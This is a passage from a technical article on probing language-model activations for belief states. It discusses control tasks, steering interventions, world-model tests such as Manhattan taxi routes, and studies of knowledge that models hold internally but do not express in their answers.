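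A stricter test leaves 1, 1, 0 and 0, 0, 1 out of the probe's training data. On the other six texts, the targets predict each other with an R² of 0.99, so a probe for b_P learns from nearly the same numbers, up to scale, as a probe for b_Q. Its reading after 1, 1, 0 then depends on what the activations contain:

| Content of the activations | Reading after 1, 1, 0 of a probe for b_P |
|---|---|
| b_P | 0.55 |
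| b_Q | 0.33 |
| A record of the three tokens, with no belief | 0.39 |

A reading above one half would be good evidence for b_P, but a reading below one half would be much weaker evidence for b_Q, because a network that had only copied the last few tokens would also produce one. The researcher would need longer histories or an intervention to tell those two cases apart.

### The four possible results

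If the probe recovers b_Q but not b_P, the network is probably tracking a process other than the one the researcher had in mind. The low score for b_P is then not evidence against the network's updating. These results don't explain why the network learned that process, and a probe for b_Q near the output may succeed regardless of how the network works. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) offers behavioral evidence of such a mismatch. Its prompts give a model data without describing the form of the process that generated them, so the model has to infer one. In a supplementary experiment on this source of error, the model's beliefs became more accurate, which suggests that the model had previously assumed a different form.

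The opposite result, where the probe recovers b_P but not b_Q, suggests that the activations contain information about the true process that the predictions do not reflect. A faulty output step would produce this pattern, but so could a badly fitted b_Q, in which case the low score would not be evidence about the network.

If a probe succeeds with both targets, the result is hard to interpret. In the example, a linear probe on a plain record of the three tokens would score 0.98 for b_P and above 0.999 for b_Q, although such a record involves no belief update. The researcher should compare both scores with those of a probe that reads only the recent tokens, then look at the histories where the targets disagree.

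If both probes fail, the network's activations still contain the information it uses to predict the next token, so failure with b_Q points to an unsuitable probe, the wrong layer or a poor description of Q. The researcher can combine the layers, try log-odds as the target, or use a small nonlinear probe. The network may also lack the information in b_P. This is more plausible if the model gives the same continuations after histories that P distinguishes, though no finite set of failed probes can prove it.

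### Control tasks and probe capacity

A more flexible probe can read more forms of a belief, but it can also learn the task on its own. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk with probes for parts of speech. They assigned a random tag to each word in the vocabulary and trained the same probes to predict these tags. Since the tags have no linguistic meaning, a probe can succeed only by memorizing which word has which tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

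| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was hardly more accurate than the linear one on real tags but far better at memorizing. Dropout, the most popular way to limit a probe's complexity, did not reliably help. In the language model ELMo, the probe on the first layer was slightly more accurate than the probe on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Its higher accuracy may only mean that words are easier to identify in the first layer.

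A high control score may be due to the representation rather than a fault in the probe. If a representation clearly identifies each word, any label attached to that word is easier to learn. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that a representation can therefore contain the information needed to predict even random labels. The paper's own probing method scored 74.5% on a control task, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, contrary to the paper's other results.

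For belief states, a matching control would assign a random belief to each string of, say, three recent tokens. A probe that does well on this task can memorize strings. A second control would shuffle the real beliefs among histories that end in the same three tokens. If the probe predicted the real beliefs no better than the shuffled ones, it would be using only information about those tokens.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used a similar pair of controls. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. States from early positions succeed more often. One control gives every state at a position the same random label, and the other shuffles the real labels within each position. Probes were scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure. All 50 probes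 in the main analysis beat the within-position control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were using more than position.

Beliefs are continuous, so accuracy is not a suitable score. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses 1 minus the ratio of the probe's error to the error of a control probe trained on randomly permuted targets. If the score uses squared error and the targets are permuted across all histories, the control probe can do little better than guess the average belief, so the score is almost the same as ordinary held-out R². Permuting targets only within groups of similar histories gives a harder comparison.

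### What one target adds to the other

Subtracting a baseline's score from a probe's score can hide information in the activations. Hewitt and colleagues describe a representation that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word's identity does not determine it. Because most words are unambiguous, a probe on this representation would score below a baseline that uses only the word's identity, even though the representation contains information the baseline lacks. To avoid this, they train one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline together with the activations. The difference in performance measures what the activations add.

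In one case study, part-of-speech information seemed to decay in the later layers of the language model RoBERTa. Supplying the word embedding as a baseline showed that only the information already in the embedding decayed. The rest persisted into deeper layers.

The same method can compare belief states. The researcher first predicts b_P from b_Q alone, which gives an R² of 0.89 in the example, and then from b_Q and the activations together. The score rises by 0.11 if the activations contain b_P and stays the same if they contain only b_Q. Swapping b_P and b_Q tests whether the activations add anything about b_Q once b_P is available.

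A record of the tokens would also produce a gain, so a gain for b_P is not yet evidence of a belief. The method also needs enough data to detect a small change.

### Scoring interventions against both processes

The history 1, 1, 0 is also useful for interventions. Suppose a network stores b_Q and uses it to predict the next token. A researcher gives the network 1, 1, 0 and then steers it towards the belief for 0, 0, 1. The chance that the next token is a 1 should then fall from 0.528 to 0.472 under P, but rise from 0.455 to 0.545 under Q.

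If the researcher steers with a map fitted to b_Q, the prediction rises to 0.545, as Q requires. With a map fitted to b_P, it falls to about 0.431, which matches neither process. A researcher who scored both attempts only against P's value of 0.472 would find that steering with b_P came closer, even though the network uses b_Q. Each intervention should therefore be scored against both P and Q. Balcells et al. and Ehrlich et al. scored theirs only against the known process, which is safe only when the model predicts almost perfectly.

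An intervention can also fail because its target is wrong, even if the network uses the activations. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) distinguished these two explanations using Pythia-1.4B, a model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. The model read a list that paired each entity with a task, then distracting text, and had to name one entity's task. When it answered wrongly, they steered its activations towards the correct answer, towards the answer a probe had decoded, or in a random direction.

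| Training step | Errors | Repaired with the correct answer | Repaired with the probe's answer | Repaired with a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |

At step 8,000, steering towards the probe's answer repaired few errors, but steering the same activations towards the correct answer had a strong effect. Someone who tried only the probe's answer might have concluded that the network did not use this part of its activations. Steering can also make correct answers wrong. Over all trials at step 8,000, steering towards the probe's answer lowered accuracy from 25.5% to 23.8%, whereas at the end of training it raised accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3%.

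### The true state behind inconsistent predictions

Sometimes a probe recovers the true belief even when the model's predictions don't fit it. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each sequence names an origin and a destination, then lists moves such as "east" or "north". The street map is a deterministic automaton, so anyone who knows the map can tell the current intersection from the sequence, and the data-relative belief is always certain.

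Compression precision measures how often two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, lead the model to allow the same continuations. It is 1 if they always do. It uses only the model's outputs, so it concerns the predictive states of Q.

| Training routes | Most likely next move is legal | Linear probe for the intersection | Compression precision | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
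|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The probes found the true intersection, but the models often made different predictions after routes that led to the same place. Q therefore distinguishes histories that are equivalent on the street map, which is strong evidence that Q and the true process differ. The result also shows that a probe can decode the true intersection even when that intersection does not determine what the model predicts next.

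Vafa and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, that the model's output contains random mistakes. They reconstructed one street map from the random-walk model's routes and another from correct routes in which they had changed moves at random, at the model's error rate. The second map was much closer to the real one. The map from the model's routes had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers over other streets.

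A high rate of legal moves is weak evidence by itself that a model tracks the board. In a simplified Connect-4, players drop disks into seven columns until every column is full. With 1,000 rows, a model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states, even though its Q has a single predictive state and carries no information about the board.

Some of the study's other scores show the problem of testing a model against the wrong target. Vafa and colleagues also tested whether the models distinguish different states, using every legal route as the standard. The model trained on shortest paths scored only 0.20 on recall, but even a perfect predictor of shortest paths would lose points on this test because it would reject most legal detours. The compression test is fairer, because two shortest routes that meet on the way to the same destination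 should continue in the same way. Its result still depends on a cutoff, since the study counts a move as allowed only if its probability is above 0.01.

Large language models showed the same inconsistency on seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, its answers about which further clues were allowed often differed between the two sets, and its compression precision was 0.21.

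### Answers a model knows but does not give

Studies of factual knowledge report a similar gap. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested three open models on about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. It defines knowledge as the share of correct-incorrect answer pairs in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. A linear probe on the activations beat every score based on the model's output probabilities. The probe's average relative advantage was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

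For about 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above all the incorrect ones even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. One question was which company made the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, but the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first.

This supports the view that a model's activations can contain information that its answers don't. But the probe read the question together with a candidate answer, so it measured whether the model could recognize the answer after seeing it. The model may not have had "Volvo Buses" available when it began to reply.

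Part of the gap is also between predictions that Q makes after different prompts. When Gekhman and colleagues asked the models whether a proposed answer was true, the probability of "True" ranked answers better than the probability of generating them. The factual truth is also not the same as b_P. If most texts that mention "B58" are about the engine, a perfect predictor of text might favor BMW too.

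Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most such knowledge is already in the output probabilities. They gave Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 proposed conclusions, half of which followed from the premises, and asked for a yes or no. It answered "yes" every time. They then measured how well three signals ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones, again by AUROC:

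| Signal | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the "yes" and "no" logits | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Linear probe on the activations | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Advantage of the probe | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The smallest model favoured "yes" less strongly when the conclusion was invalid, but it still answered "yes" every time. Moving the threshold between the two answers, using only the model's outputs, raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. Most of the apparent gap therefore came from a bias in how Q assigned probability to the two answers, and only a small part came from information that the probe could detect but the logits lacked.

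The comparison can also detect missing information. In a second task, the model had to check an ant's final position after four to six moves on a grid. The logits scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, both close to chance. On paths of two or three moves, the logits scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704, as expected if the model computed part of the answer.

Villuri and colleagues also found that probes can benefit from information in the visible text. When models wrote their own conclusions, ten simple features of the answer, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness at least as well as the hidden states did. This matters less for Gekhman and colleagues' comparison of short answers to the same question, but it is a reason to run a baseline that uses only such features.

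#### Errors do not show that the output lost the information

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) probed the final layer on trials where a model had chosen the wrong value for a variable. The probe found the correct value 73.9% of the time, which the paper interprets to mean that the information was "present but not used".

Ravulapalli and Chadha give a counterexample to this kind of inference. Suppose the correct answer is 0 half the time and 1 the other half. The logit for 0 is always 0, and the logit for 1 is −2 when the correct answer is 0 and −1 when it is 1. The model then gives 1 a probability of 0.12 or 0.27, so it always answers 0. A probe can be right every time the model is wrong, but so can anyone who sees the model's probabilities and answers 1 whenever the probability of 1 is above 0.2.

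The proper comparison is between a decoder that reads the activations and one that reads the logits. Ravulapalli and Chadha ran it on 193 errors at the end of Pythia-1.4B's training. The activation decoder was right 14.0% of the time and the logit decoder 18.1%, with no clear difference in log-loss. The test was weak, because it used only 20 training examples per class and changed the prompt wording at test time, but it gave no evidence that the output step had lost the answer.

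Other proposed causes lie further inside the network. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) proposes that wrong options can override correct knowledge, and that the layers that encode knowledge can be mismatched with those that produce the prediction. The paper's method, KAPPA, adjusts the activations so that the prediction agrees with what a probe can decode. This narrows the gap and improves accuracy, so the model can use at least some of the decodable knowledge once it is in the right form.

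None of these studies computed a belief from the model's own process and compared it with the true belief, and no published study seems to have tested both targets on natural text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* comes closest, using text from a steered model for which the exact belief was known. It describes the student's belief as a noisier version of the ideal observer's. But it did not compute a target from the student's own process, so its results cannot distinguish a noisy belief from a precise belief about a slightly different process.
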